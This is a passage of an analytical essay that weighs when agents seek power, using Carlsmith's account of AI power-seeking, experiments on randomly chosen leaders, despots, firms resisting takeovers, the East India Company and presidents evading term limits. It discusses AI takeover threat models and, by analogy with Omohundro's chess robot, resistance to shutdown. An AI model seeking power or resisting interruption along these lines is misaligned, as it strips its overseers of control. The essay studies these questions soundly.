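In the second essay of his 2025 series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out what it would take for an AI system to seek power against its makers' wishes. It would have to make plans, carry them through and notice routes to power. It would also have to care about outcomes in the world, over a period long enough to gain power and use it. People meet these conditions at least some of the time. Finally, the attempt has to look better to the agent than any alternative. Carlsmith thinks writers on AI risk,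 himself included, have often been too vague about this last condition.

One of his examples is an employee who considers hacking into her company's payment system. Her decision depends on how content she would be without stealing, how much she wants the money, how much she minds what she would have to do, and how much she fears failure. Let N be the value she puts on carrying on as usual, S the value of a successful theft, F the value of a failed one, and p again the chance of success. She does better by trying when

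p × S + (1 − p) × F > N

As long as success is better than failure, this means that p has to be greater than (N − F)/(S − F). Some illustrative numbers show how much the required chance can vary:

| Employee | N | S | F | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a comfortable job | 70 | 100 | 0 | 70% |
| Has a miserable job | 20 | 100 | 0 | 20% |
| Has a comfortable job and would only get a reprimand | 70 | 100 | 60 | 25% |
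| Has a comfortable job and hates stealing | 70 | 60 | −40 | No chance is high enough |

The first employee may look satisfied with her salary, but she would steal if she were 80% sure of success. The last employee differs from her only in disliking stealing, which lowers the value of both success and failure by 40 points, so she wouldn't steal even if success were certain.

As p approaches 100%, the value of failure and most of the difference between the first three employees stop mattering. Carlsmith thinks the classic argument for expecting AI takeover relies on a case like this, where a system could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. Such a system would have little reason to fear failure and could probably find a route that its scruples didn't rule out, so even a slight preference for being in charge would be enough to motivate a takeover. He thinks the first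 superintelligent system could plausibly be this strong, but that this isn't obvious because other capable AI systems would already exist.

Tarsney also thinks the chance of near-absolute power makes a large difference. An example with four possible outcomes shows why he doubts that options can always be ranked by power. One option lets an agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving a sixth for each of the others. An agent that likes three of the outcomes and dislikes one does better with the first option, which guarantees something it likes, than with the second, which does so only five times in six. An agent that likes just one outcome does better with the second option, because it succeeds half the time instead of a third. So no ranking of the two options by power predicts both agents' choices.

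But both would want absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Near-absolute power would be almost as attractive, unless an agent already had very good prospects or would have to give up or risk a great deal to get it. He writes that in a world like ours, even the most powerful people can't hope for anything close to absolute power, and pursuing power is risky and rules out things like a quiet private life. So he expects instrumental convergence to be of relatively little use here for predicting behavior.

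No human has ever been able to control all of humanity, so we have no record of what people would do if they could. Some people argue that because no human has done it, an AI system trained to imitate humans wouldn't try to either. They add that few people even look for the means, and that someone with 10 million dollars would probably put it in index funds rather than gamble it on a chance at 10 trillion. A critic can accept this and still expect that more than a tenth of people would take 10 trillion dollars without anyone's consent if they could keep it and spend it. Both sides are guessing about a situation that nobody has faced, but smaller increases in power are common enough to study.

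### Leaders chosen at random

In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) appointed leaders at random to isolate the effect of power on them. Observing people who already hold power can't do this, because those who most want to abuse power may also try hardest to get it.

In their first study, 162 of 478 Swiss business students became leaders, and each decided how to divide real money with one follower or three. A leader could keep the default division, pay the followers a little more, or gain 50 points at a total cost to the followers of 60. Some leaders could also gain 150 points at a total cost of 180. The followers sat in the same room but had no say, and nobody knew who had led whom. The researchers' statistical model gives the share of leaders who enriched themselves at the followers' expense:

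| Selfish options | One follower | Three followers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 points only | 39% | 61% |
| 50 or 150 points | 59% | 78% |

Leaders were certain to succeed if they took the money, and punishment was practically impossible, so limited capability can't explain why some declined. If those who took it with the least power would also have taken it with the most, then about four in ten leaders would take it at either level of power, four in ten only with more power, and two in ten at neither level.

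In the second study, Bendahan and colleagues first asked the students what a responsible leader should do. Only 3% chose the selfish option, and the researchers announced this result to everyone before the game. Each leader then made 15 decisions. Some had one follower throughout, while others gained two more followers after the fifth decision and the 150-point option after the tenth. Among leaders who had not endorsed the selfish option beforehand, 47% of those whose power stayed the same never chose it in the last ten decisions, compared with 19% of those who gained power. Leaders who scored high on a test of honesty behaved better at the start, but gaining power affected them too.

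Bendahan and colleagues explain this with a model in which breaking a social norm is unpleasant, but less so for the powerful. A leader's satisfaction is

U = L + lx − d × max(x − n, 0)

where L is his starting pay, x is how much he takes, l is his gain from each unit taken, n is the most that the norm allows, and d is his discomfort for each unit beyond it. If l is 5 and d is 6, he stops at the norm. If power lowers d to 4, he takes as much as he can. University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism*, which describes an experiment with 206 people, likewise holds that power changes the person who has it.

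The results don't require that, however. A leader whose dislike of acting selfishly is worth a fixed 100 points will refuse to do it for 50 points but will do it for 150, just as more pay might tempt the nurse to miss her son's birthday. Adding followers gave the leader more power, but it also split a 60-point loss among three people instead of leaving it to one. A leader unwilling to take 60 points from a single student might take 20 from each of three.

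If larger rewards outweigh fixed scruples, we can learn something about how people would use great power from how they respond to small temptations. But if power weakens the scruples themselves, people who now have little power will seem more restrained than they would be as rulers. The stakes were small in either case, since leaders in the second study earned between 35 and 98 dollars.

### Despots and the people who stop them

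Laura Betzig's *Despotism and Differential Reproduction* (1986) examined how people settled conflicts in more than a hundred societies. According to Kyle Summers, in *The evolutionary ecology of despotism*, she found that as societies gained more levels of hierarchy, their elites became more able to kill commoners with impunity and to impose taxes and fines. The rulers typically used this power to have more children and to help their relatives do the same. Betzig treats power as a means to reproduction.

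Betzig's later paper, *Means, variances, and ranges in reproductive success* (2012), compares how widely men's numbers of children varied. The range reached 15 or 16 among hunter-gatherers and 80 or 85 among people who herded animals or gardened. Emperors from Mesopotamia to Peru fathered hundreds. *An evolutionary case for polygyny to counter demographic collapse* argues that male foragers were little able to acquire many wives, but that selection did little to stop them wanting to. Even leading foragers could rarely provide for more than four wives. Once farming produced large surpluses, powerful men built harems.

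Summers thinks despotism could have appeared without any change in people's inherited tendencies over the last 10,000 years, because old tendencies could have produced new behavior in new conditions. This fits the limited-capability explanation well. But most of the despots in the record belonged to a small and unusual group, and some had fought their way to the top.

Studying only people who gained great wealth or power can mislead, because risk-takers may be overrepresented among them. Suppose that 1,000 cautious people and 1,000 gamblers start with equal fortunes. The cautious people keep theirs, while each gambler stakes everything ten times in a row on a bet with a 60% chance of doubling it. About six gamblers will still have any money, and each will be 1,024 times as rich as a cautious person. Someone who studied only the richest people would conclude that everyone gambles everything.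 Heirs to a throne are a somewhat better sample than conquerors because they qualified by birth, although many had to fight their brothers for the crown.

The link between hierarchy and despotism also has exceptions. In *The Ecological-Evolutionary Typology of Human Societies and the Evolution of Social Inequality*, Nielsen (2003) found that powerful men's monopolization of women rose from foraging societies to those that combined metalworking with hand-tool farming, then fell in societies that used the plough. Yet about half of the plough societies were states, compared with 11% of the hand-tool societies, so more political hierarchy went with less despotism, at least in this respect. Ross and colleagues (2023) compared 90 human societies with 49 mammalian species and found that reproductive inequality differs less between men and women than it typically does between the sexes in other mammals.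 Emperors who fathered hundreds of children show what a man may do with almost unchecked power, but they are not typical of men.

The anthropologist Christopher Boehm attributes foragers' equality to the way groups act against members who try to dominate. His survey of foraging peoples in Australia, North America, Africa and Asia, which Summers summarises, found that groups everywhere criticised, ridiculed, disobeyed or deserted such members, and in some cases expelled or executed them. Groups would hardly need these methods if nobody ever tried to take charge, so foragers' equality probably doesn't show that people have little wish to dominate unless they are taught to.

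Boehm argues that hunting weapons made this kind of control easier, because a group could kill even its strongest member at low risk. If each spear-thrower has a 20% chance of hitting him, the chance that at least one of ten hits him is 89%. He can also strike back at only one of them at a time. A man in such a group may therefore behave modestly all his life even though he wants to be chief.

Biologists who study how animals share reproduction call the share a dominant animal gives up to avoid a fight a "peace incentive". Suppose that control of a group is worth 10 offspring, and that an unrelated subordinate has a 30% chance of winning a fight to the death. Fighting is worth 3 offspring to him on average, so the dominant has to leave him at least that many. If his chance falls to 5%, half an offspring is enough. The dominant's wants haven't changed, but it can keep more because the subordinate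 is weaker. Something similar may have happened when early rulers gained stores of grain to pay guards, and when mountains or deserts kept their subjects from leaving.

Foragers enforce equality, and they may also value it. Members of a coalition strong enough to stop a bully could rob everyone outside it, but they usually share meat widely even when there is plenty. They may do so, however, because others could punish them too if they didn't.

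### Powerful people who stopped short

Some people have turned down power they might have seized. George Washington gave up command of the American army in 1783, after winning the war, and went home to his estate. Between 1945 and 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, and its leaders did not use them to rule the world. These cases count against the idea that people always take whatever they can, though even an ambitious leader might have stopped where they did. Washington might have failed if he had tried to become a dictator, and he had a comfortable life to lose. The United States had few bombs at first and faced a huge Soviet army in Europe. In the employee's terms, p was well below 100% and N was high.

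The students who refused money in Bendahan's game are better evidence of unwillingness, although only small sums were at stake.

Societies usually restrain people in both ways at once. Carlsmith observes that we prevent crime by making it hard to get away with and by teaching children that it is wrong, and that we don't require people to be trustworthy with unlimited power. To learn which restraint is working, a researcher would have to weaken one and leave the other in place. Ancient Athens largely removed the selection problem by choosing most of its officials by lot, but it also audited them when their terms ended. A cleaner test would be to appoint officials by lot, audit a random half of them, and tell them all in advance who will be audited. If those who knew they wouldn't be audited took no more than the others, fear of punishment could not be what restrained them.

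How people behave before they are strong enough to seize power also gives evidence of whether they would. A politician who would seize power if he could has reason to recruit loyal officers, weaken the courts and put off any rule that would bind him later. One who would never seize it loses nothing by accepting such a rule, unless he fears that his rivals will ignore it. An ambitious politician who expected to be judged this way could still hide his intentions for a while by supporting rules that he planned to repeal.

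### Humanity as a whole

Individual people have always faced others who could stop them, but humanity as a whole has long had no such rival, and it has expanded enormously. People and their livestock now outweigh all wild mammals many times over, and farming and forestry take a substantial share of the plant matter that grows on land each year.

In *Can the AI be satisfied*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use chimpanzees to show how the pursuit of resources can harm a weaker party. Chimpanzees are endangered, although many people work to protect them and hardly anyone wishes them harm. People destroy chimpanzee habitat in the course of getting land and wood. Having plenty of land already doesn't prevent this, because people can keep what they have and take more.

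Much of this expansion is compatible with modest individual wants, because total demand can grow with the population even if each person wants only a fixed amount. Suppose every family wants only one hectare of land. If the number of families grows by 1% a year, they will together need 2.7 times as much land after a century.

Even widespread concern for chimpanzees may not be enough to protect their forest. If 1,000 people each have the chance to clear it, and each is 99% likely to leave it alone, the chance that all of them will do so is less than 1 in 20,000. Protecting the forest therefore takes either near-universal restraint or an external check, such as a law enforced by rangers.

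The chimpanzees' losses are good evidence that a weak group can't rely on the mild goodwill of a much stronger one. The losses are less useful for predicting what a single powerful agent would do, because humanity has no common plan and nobody decided how much forest to leave. A single owner who cared about chimpanzees as much as the average person does might have kept more of the forest, without having to persuade other owners to do the same.

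## Firms as goal pursuers without appetites

Unlike humanity as a whole, a large company has a common plan, and it can direct hundreds of thousands of people towards goals that no single person could reach. It also has no appetites and did not evolve to feel satisfied. If people and animals stopped accumulating only because they evolved to feel satisfied, we would expect firms to continue until something external stopped them. However, the people who run firms do have appetites, which complicates most of the evidence.

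### Grace's corporation argument

Grace restates the case for AI catastrophe with corporations in place of AI systems. Corporations tend to be goal-directed, because pursuing goals is profitable. Their goals differ from humanity's, and a company that aimed only at revenue might eventually gain enough influence to pursue it in ways that blatantly harm society. Corporations can do far more than any individual, so by this reasoning they should gradually gain resources and power until they control the future. Yet few people expect corporations to destroy humanity. Grace argues that if these steps lead to a conclusion we reject for corporations, they aren't enough to establish it for AI.

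She expects critics to reply that corporations are made up of people who can rein them in, that corporations aren't smart enough, or that they aren't coherent enough. Any of these replies may be correct, but then anyone making the argument about AI has to mention the limit and explain why AI systems would lack it.

Defenders of the AI argument can try to distinguish AI systems from firms. A company with 100,000 employees employs about one in 80,000 of the world's people and has no obvious way to become stronger than all the others. Its managers need employees to carry out their orders, and those employees can refuse, resign or call a journalist. Employees also want different things, so the company puts much of its effort into getting them to work together. An AI system that could run many copies of itself might escape these limits if the copies shared its goals.

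This reply weakens Grace's comparison, but it also means we can't infer from corporations that a strong, unified agent would restrain itself. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations* objects that Grace chose the wrong organisations. The American and Chinese governments are much more powerful than any company, and we should expect the most powerful human organisations to pose the largest risks.

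### Why firms stop growing

The economist Ronald Coase explained in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) why firms do some work themselves and pay outsiders for the rest. Using the market means finding suppliers, agreeing on prices and enforcing contracts. A firm can avoid much of this by doing the work itself, but its managers then have to organise it, and they make more mistakes as they take on more. According to Coase, a firm should expand until organising one more task internally costs as much as arranging it through the market.

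Suppose a furniture maker spends 10 dollars arranging each task it buys from outside, and managing the nth task internally costs 2 + n/100 dollars. It should do 800 tasks itself, because managing the 800th also costs 10 dollars. If better software cuts the cost of managing the nth task to 2 + n/200 dollars, the firm should grow to 1,600 tasks. But if the software also cuts the cost of arranging an outside task to 6 dollars, the firm should still do only 800 itself. Coase recognised that inventions often change both costs, so better tools don't always make firms larger.

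Coase's rule resembles Charnov's because the firm stops bringing work in-house when an outside alternative becomes better, not when it has enough. The furniture maker would still take free money. It can also become much richer without directing more work, for example by designing chairs and paying other companies to build them.

### Targets that are good enough

Coase's rule assumes that managers can compare the two costs. Herbert Simon, who worked in economics and psychology, doubted that people could find the best option in most real decisions. In the 1950s he proposed that they "satisfice", meaning they take the first option they find that meets their standard. A retailer that needs a warehouse within 20 miles for less than a million dollars might buy the first suitable one it finds.

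Richard Cyert and James March applied this idea to organisations in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They described a firm as a coalition of people with different aims. In their account, the firm has separate targets for production, inventory, sales, market share and profit. Managers deal with these targets one at a time and search for new methods mainly when the firm misses a target. A firm that is meeting its targets may therefore pass up profitable opportunities.

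The targets move, though. In Cyert and March's model, the next target is

G(next) = a₁G + a₂E + a₃C

where G is the current target, E is what the firm achieved, C is what comparable firms achieved, and the three weights add up to 1. Suppose the target was 10 million dollars of profit, the firm made 14 million and its rivals made 12 million. With weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the next target is 12 million. Like the taxi driver after a lucky morning, the firm soon treats part of its gain as normal. Its target also rises when its rivals do well, even if its own profit hasn't changed.

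Satisficing therefore limits how hard managers look for opportunities more than it limits what the firm accumulates over many years. Cyert and March's firm could stop for good if its target were fixed, but the target keeps rising as long as the firm's results and those of its rivals improve.

### No typical size

Axtell (2001), in *Zipf distribution of US firm sizes*, found that the probability that an American firm is larger than a given size is inversely proportional to that size, a pattern called Zipf's law. Firms with at least 1,000 employees are therefore about a tenth as common as firms with at least 100. If firms shared a natural stopping point, many of them should instead be about the same size, as adult animals of one species usually are.

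Axtell's draft, *U.S. Firm Sizes are Zipf Distributed*, includes counts of firms in 1997. Adding them up shows what share of the firms above each size were also above three times that size:

| Employees | Firms at least this large | Share at least three times as large |
|---|---|---|
| 365 | 22,311 | 33% |
| 1,094 | 7,408 | 34% |
| 3,281 | 2,499 | 34% |
| 9,842 | 842 | 28% |
| 29,525 | 232 | 23% |
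| 88,574 | 54 | 11% |

Under Zipf's law, every share in the last column would be a third. The law works well up to about 10,000 employees. The largest firms are rarer than it predicts, although there are few of them to count. In *Heavy tailed but not Zipf*, Kondo, Lewis and Stella (2023) used confidential census data and found that other curves describe American firms better, even among the very large ones. They still found a heavy tail, with giant firms much more common than they would be under a bell curve.

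Individual firms may still have stopping points. A village bakery might stop growing once it serves everyone there, while a carmaker can sell to the whole world. Firm sizes can also spread out without any firm aiming at a particular size if each one grows or shrinks by a random percentage every year. The distribution of firm sizes is therefore evidence against a limit shared by all firms, but not against limits that depend on the market or on luck.

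### Spare cash

In 1986 the economist Michael Jensen argued that managers tend to expand their firms beyond the size that is best for shareholders, because larger firms give managers more power and usually more pay. He was most concerned about free cash flow, the cash left after a firm has funded every project worth more than it costs. Suppose a company has $100 million and needs only $30 million for such projects. Its shareholders would do better if they received the other $70 million, but its managers may prefer to spend it on buying a rival or an unrelated business, which is called empire building. Jensen's main example was the oil industry, where companies with plenty of cash kept drilling and bought businesses outside the industry, often with poor returns.

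Some evidence supports his theory. In *Corporate Takeover Defenses*, Karpoff and Wittry (2022) cite two studies in which firms better protected from takeovers were more likely to make acquisitions that reduced their own value. But they also cite a study of German firms in which protection was associated with acquisitions that increased value.

Firms also hold a lot of cash. Bates, Kahle and Stulz (2009) found that the average ratio of cash to total assets at American industrial firms more than doubled between 1980 and 2006. They attributed much of the rise to riskier income and to firms holding less inventory and doing more research. They found no consistent evidence that conflicts between managers and shareholders contributed. Holding cash in reserve is instrumental accumulation, but the size of the reserve depends on the danger it protects against, as it does with the starlings' fat reserves.

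Many firms also return cash to shareholders by paying dividends or buying back shares. In 2024 the large American companies in the S&P 500 returned well over a trillion dollars this way. An agent that valued resources only for its own future projects would have little reason to do this. Firms do it because their owners can claim the profits, and the owners may then invest the money in other firms. So payouts show that a firm can give up resources, but not that its owners want no more.

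### Managers with less to fear

If managers would like to build empires but fear losing their jobs, they should expand their firms when that fear weakens. Bertrand and Mullainathan tested this in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (2003), using laws that made hostile takeovers harder. In a hostile takeover, a buyer acquires a company against the wishes of its managers and often replaces them. Between 1985 and 1991, 30 American states passed laws that stopped a buyer from merging with a company or selling its assets for three to five years unless the company's board had agreed in advance. Many buyers in the 1980s planned to pay for their purchases by selling those assets.

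A state's law protects companies registered there, wherever their factories are. Bertrand and Mullainathan could therefore compare two factories in New York, one owned by a company registered in Delaware and the other by a company registered in California. When Delaware passed its law in 1988, only the first company gained protection, but a local recession would have affected both factories. Their data covered 1976 to 1995 and contained 224,188 observations, each describing one factory in one year.

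Protected companies opened or bought fewer factories, but they also closed or sold fewer. Both rates fell by about two percentage points, from roughly 6.5% and 9% a year, so the number of factories still shrank by about 2.5% a year. Bertrand and Mullainathan found no significant change in the overall size of firms or in their spending on existing factories. Wages rose by about 1% for production workers and 4% for white-collar workers, while productivity and profitability fell.

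They concluded that the average manager prefers a quiet life. Opening a factory means finding a good project and learning how to run it, and closing one means laying people off and perhaps fighting a union. Managers who felt safer did less of both and may have paid higher wages partly to avoid conflict. This is evidence against a general drive to expand, because managers with such a drive should have used their new freedom to open factories and keep the old ones.

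The study did find one sign of empire building: employment in head offices and similar workplaces rose by roughly a tenth, although the estimate was imprecise. It also suggests that empire building looks more common in studies of acquisitions because those studies overrepresent managers who like expanding.

The laws may not have given managers as much freedom as this comparison assumes. Earlier studies disagreed about whether the laws reduced takeovers, and managers still needed the support of their boards. Karpoff and Wittry (2018), in *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments*, reexamined nine studies that used state antitakeover laws and found that the conclusions changed substantially after accounting for other laws, court decisions and firms' existing defences. This is a reason to be cautious about any result that depends on these laws, including the quiet life finding.

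### How firms resist takeovers

A takeover can interrupt a firm's plans by putting someone else in charge. Firms try to prevent this with takeover defences, such as rules that let shareholders replace only some of the directors each year. According to Karpoff and Wittry, more than 99% of established American firms in a large database had at least one of six common defences, as did 92% of firms that had just sold shares to the public for the first time. (The first figure falls to 97% for 2007–2016 after researchers corrected errors in the data.)

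The best-known takeover defence is the poison pill, which lets every shareholder except the would-be buyer purchase new shares at a discount once the buyer's stake passes a certain size. Suppose a company has 100 shares worth 10 dollars each and a buyer acquires 15. If the other shareholders then buy one new share for 5 dollars for each of the 85 they hold, the company will have 185 shares. The buyer's stake falls from 15% to about 8%, and its value falls from 150 dollars to about 116.

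A firm may resist a takeover to protect its goals, much as Omohundro's chess robot protects its off switch, but its managers may also resist to keep their jobs, even when the owners would gain. A takeover might end a long research project that investors undervalue, or break promises to an important customer, and in those cases resistance helps the firm do what its owners want. Karpoff and Wittry describe evidence for both explanations. They suggest that defences tend to help young firms, which rely heavily on a few business relationships, and to harm older ones. In one study, defences went from helpful to harmful about four or five years after a firm first sold shares to the public. Yet firms up to 15 years old remove a defence in only 1.3% of years, so many seem to keep their defences after shareholders have stopped benefiting from them.

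Golden parachutes are large payments to executives who lose their jobs after a takeover. Most evidence indicates that they make takeovers more likely. We would expect this if managers resist takeovers partly to protect their own jobs, since the payment leaves them with less to lose. Researchers have nonetheless often counted golden parachutes as a defence, because they make a takeover more expensive.

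A firm sometimes resists a takeover by giving up resources. It may sell assets that the buyer wants or spend its cash buying back shares. Instrumental convergence predicts that agents will want both resources and continued control, but a firm can't always have both, and its managers may accept a smaller firm to keep running it.

Takeover defences often fail, and the law limits which ones a firm can use. Twitter's board adopted a poison pill in April 2022 after Elon Musk tried to buy the company, but agreed to sell it to him ten days later. Poison pills are illegal in Britain, Australia and many countries in the European Union. American firms have more defences than firms elsewhere largely because American law gives their directors more freedom to resist.

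### The East India Company

In 1600 Queen Elizabeth I gave a group of London merchants a monopoly on English trade with Asia. For about a century and a half, their East India Company mainly traded from fortified coastal settlements. Then the Mughal Empire, which had ruled most of India, broke up into competing states. The company's soldiers defeated the ruler of Bengal in 1757, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes there. The company used the taxes to pay soldiers, who conquered more land to tax. By the early nineteenth century, it had an army of around 200,000 and ruled much of India.

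This is instrumental accumulation on an enormous scale. The merchants wanted profits from trade, and they came to use territory and an army to get them. When local rivals were weak and the British government was months away by sea, a commercial goal was enough to produce a government. So the corporate version of the AI argument is more plausible than it first appears, at least as a warning about conquest.

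Shareholders' desire for profit doesn't fully explain the company's expansion. Its directors in London often objected to wars because they were expensive, but their letters took months to reach India, and officials there could win promotion and private fortunes by fighting. Like Jensen's managers, these officials expanded the firm partly for themselves. Conquest did not keep the company solvent, and in 1772 the company had to ask the British government for a loan.

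The company was also unusual for a firm because its charters allowed it to raise troops and make war. The Dutch East India Company had similar powers and also conquered territory, but most firms have never had such an opportunity. The British company stopped because the state curbed it, not because it had enough. Parliament increased its control from 1773 and had ended the company's trading monopolies by 1833. After the company's Indian soldiers began a rebellion in 1857, the British Crown took over its territory and army.

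## Resistance to interruption: leaders who will not leave office

Company directors who fight off a takeover may want to finish what they started, or to keep their jobs. A president whose legal term is running out can have the same mixture of reasons, and much more power to act on them. A term limit comes close to the shutdown tests that researchers run on AI models, because it sets the date of the interruption years in advance and everyone can see how the president responds.

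Suppose a president's last term ends three years before the railway she is building will be finished. She may want to stay in office to finish it, just as Omohundro's chess robot has reason to prevent people from switching it off. She may instead want to stay because her successor is likely to put her on trial, a reason she would have even if the railway were finished. Or she may value the office for itself and want to remain president even with no projects left to complete.

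A president might refuse to leave office because she wants to finish a railway, because she wants to stay out of prison, or because she loves the office for its own sake. Only the first is the kind of instrumental reason that the accumulation claim describes. Staying in office to avoid prison is also instrumental, but the danger comes from how her country treats former presidents, and it would disappear if the country left them alone, even if her goals stayed the same. Loving the office for its own sake is a final goal, which some people have and others don't.

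How much the railway matters to her decision depends on who would succeed her. Suppose the finished line is worth 100 to her and she would have a 90% chance of completing it. If an opponent would have only a 30% chance, staying adds 60 in expected value. If an ally would have an 85% chance, staying adds just 5, and a small risk or scruple is enough to make her leave. A president who fears prison needs a believable promise of safety instead, and neither an allied successor nor a promise of safety would satisfy one who loves the office.

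Speeches are poor evidence of a president's reason for staying, because all three presidents would say that the country needs them. In *Democracy, Development, and Career Trajectories of Former Political Leaders*, the political scientist Alexander Baturo quotes Barack Obama's 2015 address to the African Union. Obama argued that a leader who claims to be the only person able to hold the nation together has failed to build it. He said of his own departure, "I can find other ways to serve."

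### Sixty attempts to stay

Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, surveyed countries whose constitutions limited presidential terms at any point since 2000. They found 234 dates, in 106 countries up to August 2018, on which a president's last permitted term was due to end. A president who won an extension counts again when it runs out. Colombia's Álvaro Uribe, for example, counts twice, because he got the constitution amended before his limit in 2006 but failed to do so again before 2010.

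To identify an attempt, Versteeg and her colleagues looked for a formal step, such as a proposed amendment or a court case. They counted a less formal campaign only if the president took concrete steps and the proposal caused serious unrest, so talk alone didn't qualify. *The Twice and Future President* (Mulholland, 2025) discusses "Trump 2028" merchandise, which the same rule would exclude.

They found 60 attempts, or about one for every four dates. Among presidents who reached the end of their last term, about a third tried to stay, and outside the strongest democracies about half did. (In six of the 60 attempts, the person who stood to benefit was a former or future president.) No president simply ignored the constitution. The table sorts the attempts by their main method:

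| Method | Attempts | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the constitution | 40 | 15 |
| Asking the courts to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 1 |
| Installing a successor whom the president can control | 6 | 4 |
| Writing a new constitution and restarting the count | 5 | 0 |
| Delaying the election | 3 | 0 |

A third of the attempts failed, mostly because other people resisted. Popular opposition defeated 12 of the 15 failed amendments, and protesters in Paraguay and Burkina Faso set fire to the parliament. Only one court, Colombia's Constitutional Court, stopped an attempt, while courts helped the president in 30% of the successful attempts.

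Presidents seem to ask for as much as they think they can get. Sixteen of the proposed amendments would have abolished term limits, and all 16 passed. Fifteen would have added one term, and 11 of those failed. Versteeg and colleagues suggest that the strongest presidents try to abolish the limit while weaker ones ask for less. A president who requests a single extra term may therefore want more but lack the power to get it. Tajikistan's Emomali Rahmon won the right to two more seven-year terms in 2003 and had the limit removed in 2016.

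Presidents have kept using these methods since the survey ended. El Salvador's constitution barred consecutive terms, but in 2021 President Nayib Bukele's party used its new legislative majority to replace the constitutional judges, and the new judges ruled that he could run again. He won easily in 2024. In July 2025 the legislature abolished the limit and lengthened the term from five years to six. Alassane Ouattara of Ivory Coast argued that a new constitution had reset his term count, and won a third term in 2020 and a fourth in 2025. Another court succeeded in 2024, when Senegal's Constitutional Council overturned a delay of almost ten months to the presidential election. President Macky Sall left office that April.

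### When the successor shares the goal

A president who cares only about a project should be fairly content with a successor who will carry it on. Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party supplied eleven consecutive presidents between 1938 and 2000, who all left on time, and their departures interrupted the party's work very little. But party colleagues waiting their turn also had strong reason to block a president who tried to stay. The record is therefore equally consistent with presidents leaving because they were content with their successors and with presidents leaving because their colleagues would have stopped them from staying.

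The project explanation fits Vladimir Putin less well. Russia's constitution required him to step down in 2008 after two consecutive terms. He became prime minister and kept control while Dmitry Medvedev served as president, then returned to the presidency in 2012. If Putin had wanted only to see his policies continue, he would have had less reason to come back. He may have valued the office itself or worried that Medvedev would become independent.

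That worry is reasonable, because a president can't easily control a successor who holds all the powers of the office. Choosing a relative doesn't solve the problem. Robert Mugabe's party turned against him in 2017 when he tried to make his wife the next president of Zimbabwe, and he lost power.

### What happens to leaders afterwards

Goemans (2008), in *Which Way Out?*, recorded what happened to national leaders in the year after they lost office, using data on 2,130 leaders from 164 countries between 1919 and 2003. Among those who left according to their country's rules, for example after an election or at a term limit, 8% suffered exile, prison or death. Among those removed irregularly, usually by force, 80% did. About 41% went into exile, 22% to prison and 18% died.

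These averages suggest that fear of punishment is a poor reason for most leaders to overstay, if every punishment is treated as equally bad. If a president who clings to office has a probability q of eventually losing it by force, his risk of punishment is at least 0.8q. That exceeds the 8% risk he would face after leaving properly whenever q is above 10%.

A president with crimes to hide faces a higher risk than average, however. If he has a 70% chance of going to prison when he leaves, staying in office can be safer unless his chance of losing it by force is above about 88%. Goemans gives a similar wartime example from his earlier research. German and Russian leaders continued the First World War after they realised they were losing, because of what they expected to happen to them if they lost office.

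The 8% figure also leaves out leaders who were too frightened to leave. Suppose 90 presidents would each face a 2% risk of punishment after leaving office and ten would each face a 70% risk. If all 100 left, about 9% would be punished. If the ten at high risk stayed, the rate among those who left would be only about 2%, which would greatly understate the danger to the ten still in office.

Punishment can also come more than a year after a leader leaves office. Mohamed Ould Abdel Aziz stepped down as president of Mauritania in 2019 at the end of his second term, although members of his party had petitioned to remove the term limit. A year later he would have counted as unpunished, but in 2023 a court sentenced him to five years in prison for corruption, and in 2025 an appeal court increased the sentence to 15 years.

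Rulers may hold on to office because they have seen earlier rulers punished after leaving it. *Introducing Archigos* (Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, 2009), which describes the dataset behind this research, reports that recent transitions to democracy were more likely to fail where autocratic rulers were punished after leaving office. But countries that punish former rulers may also be less stable for other reasons.

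Exile is difficult to classify as a punishment. Krcmaric, in *I'll Be Back?*, describes comfortable exile as a golden parachute that can persuade an embattled ruler to leave office. If exile doesn't count as punishment, the share of irregularly removed leaders who are punished falls from 80% to about 40%.

Baturo examines more directly what presidents stand to lose. In *The Stakes of Losing Office, Term Limits and Democracy* (2010), he argues that whether a president tries to overstay depends on how valuable office is, especially where the state is large and corruption is common, and on how likely he is to keep his assets and immunity from prosecution afterwards. He reaches a similar conclusion in *Democracy, Dictatorship, and Term Limits*, which studies presidents since 1960, and adds the fear of losing status.

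A president who stays in office for immunity clearly fears what would follow removal. Staying for income is harder to classify, because he may want the money for other purposes. The office would then be a resource he is trying to keep, which is instrumental accumulation, though of money rather than of time to finish a project. Baturo's explanation doesn't mention unfinished projects, perhaps because they matter little, or perhaps only because corruption and legal danger are easier to measure than a president's plans.

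### Paying leaders to go

If presidents stay because leaving would make them poorer and less important, someone could pay them to leave. The businessman Mo Ibrahim created a prize for this purpose, open to former African leaders who have governed well. Versteeg and colleagues note that the leader must have served only the term the constitution allowed. The prize was set at $5 million over ten years, followed by $200,000 a year for life. The first winner, in 2007, was Joaquim Chissano, who had stepped down as president of Mozambique although he could have run again.

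The prize makes leaving more attractive, but mostly to leaders who were likely to leave anyway. A president who takes 50 million dollars a year from the treasury would make the prize's 5 million in about five weeks, and he would have no chance of winning. An honest president can't count on winning either, because the prize committee found no suitable winner in most years and chose only six between 2007 and 2021, apart from an honorary award to Nelson Mandela. If she thinks she has a one-in-five chance, she should value the 5 million dollars at about 1 million. The prize also can't protect anyone from prosecution.

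The prize might still work by making a timely departure more prestigious. Studying the winners can't show whether it does, since only leaders who left on time could win. Researchers would have to test whether African presidents became more likely to leave on time after 2007, compared with similar presidents elsewhere. Other changes in African politics would make even that comparison hard to interpret.

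A good career after office may be a more dependable reward. Baturo traced 1,171 leaders who left office between 1960 and 2010. Leaving aside those who went to prison or into exile, almost half stayed in politics, and others went into business, public service, universities or charities. Almost a third retired completely. He argues that leaders find it easier to leave when they can see that their predecessors had careers after office. Many of these leaders stayed in politics, so their departures don't show that they had lost interest in power.

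### Who is in the sample

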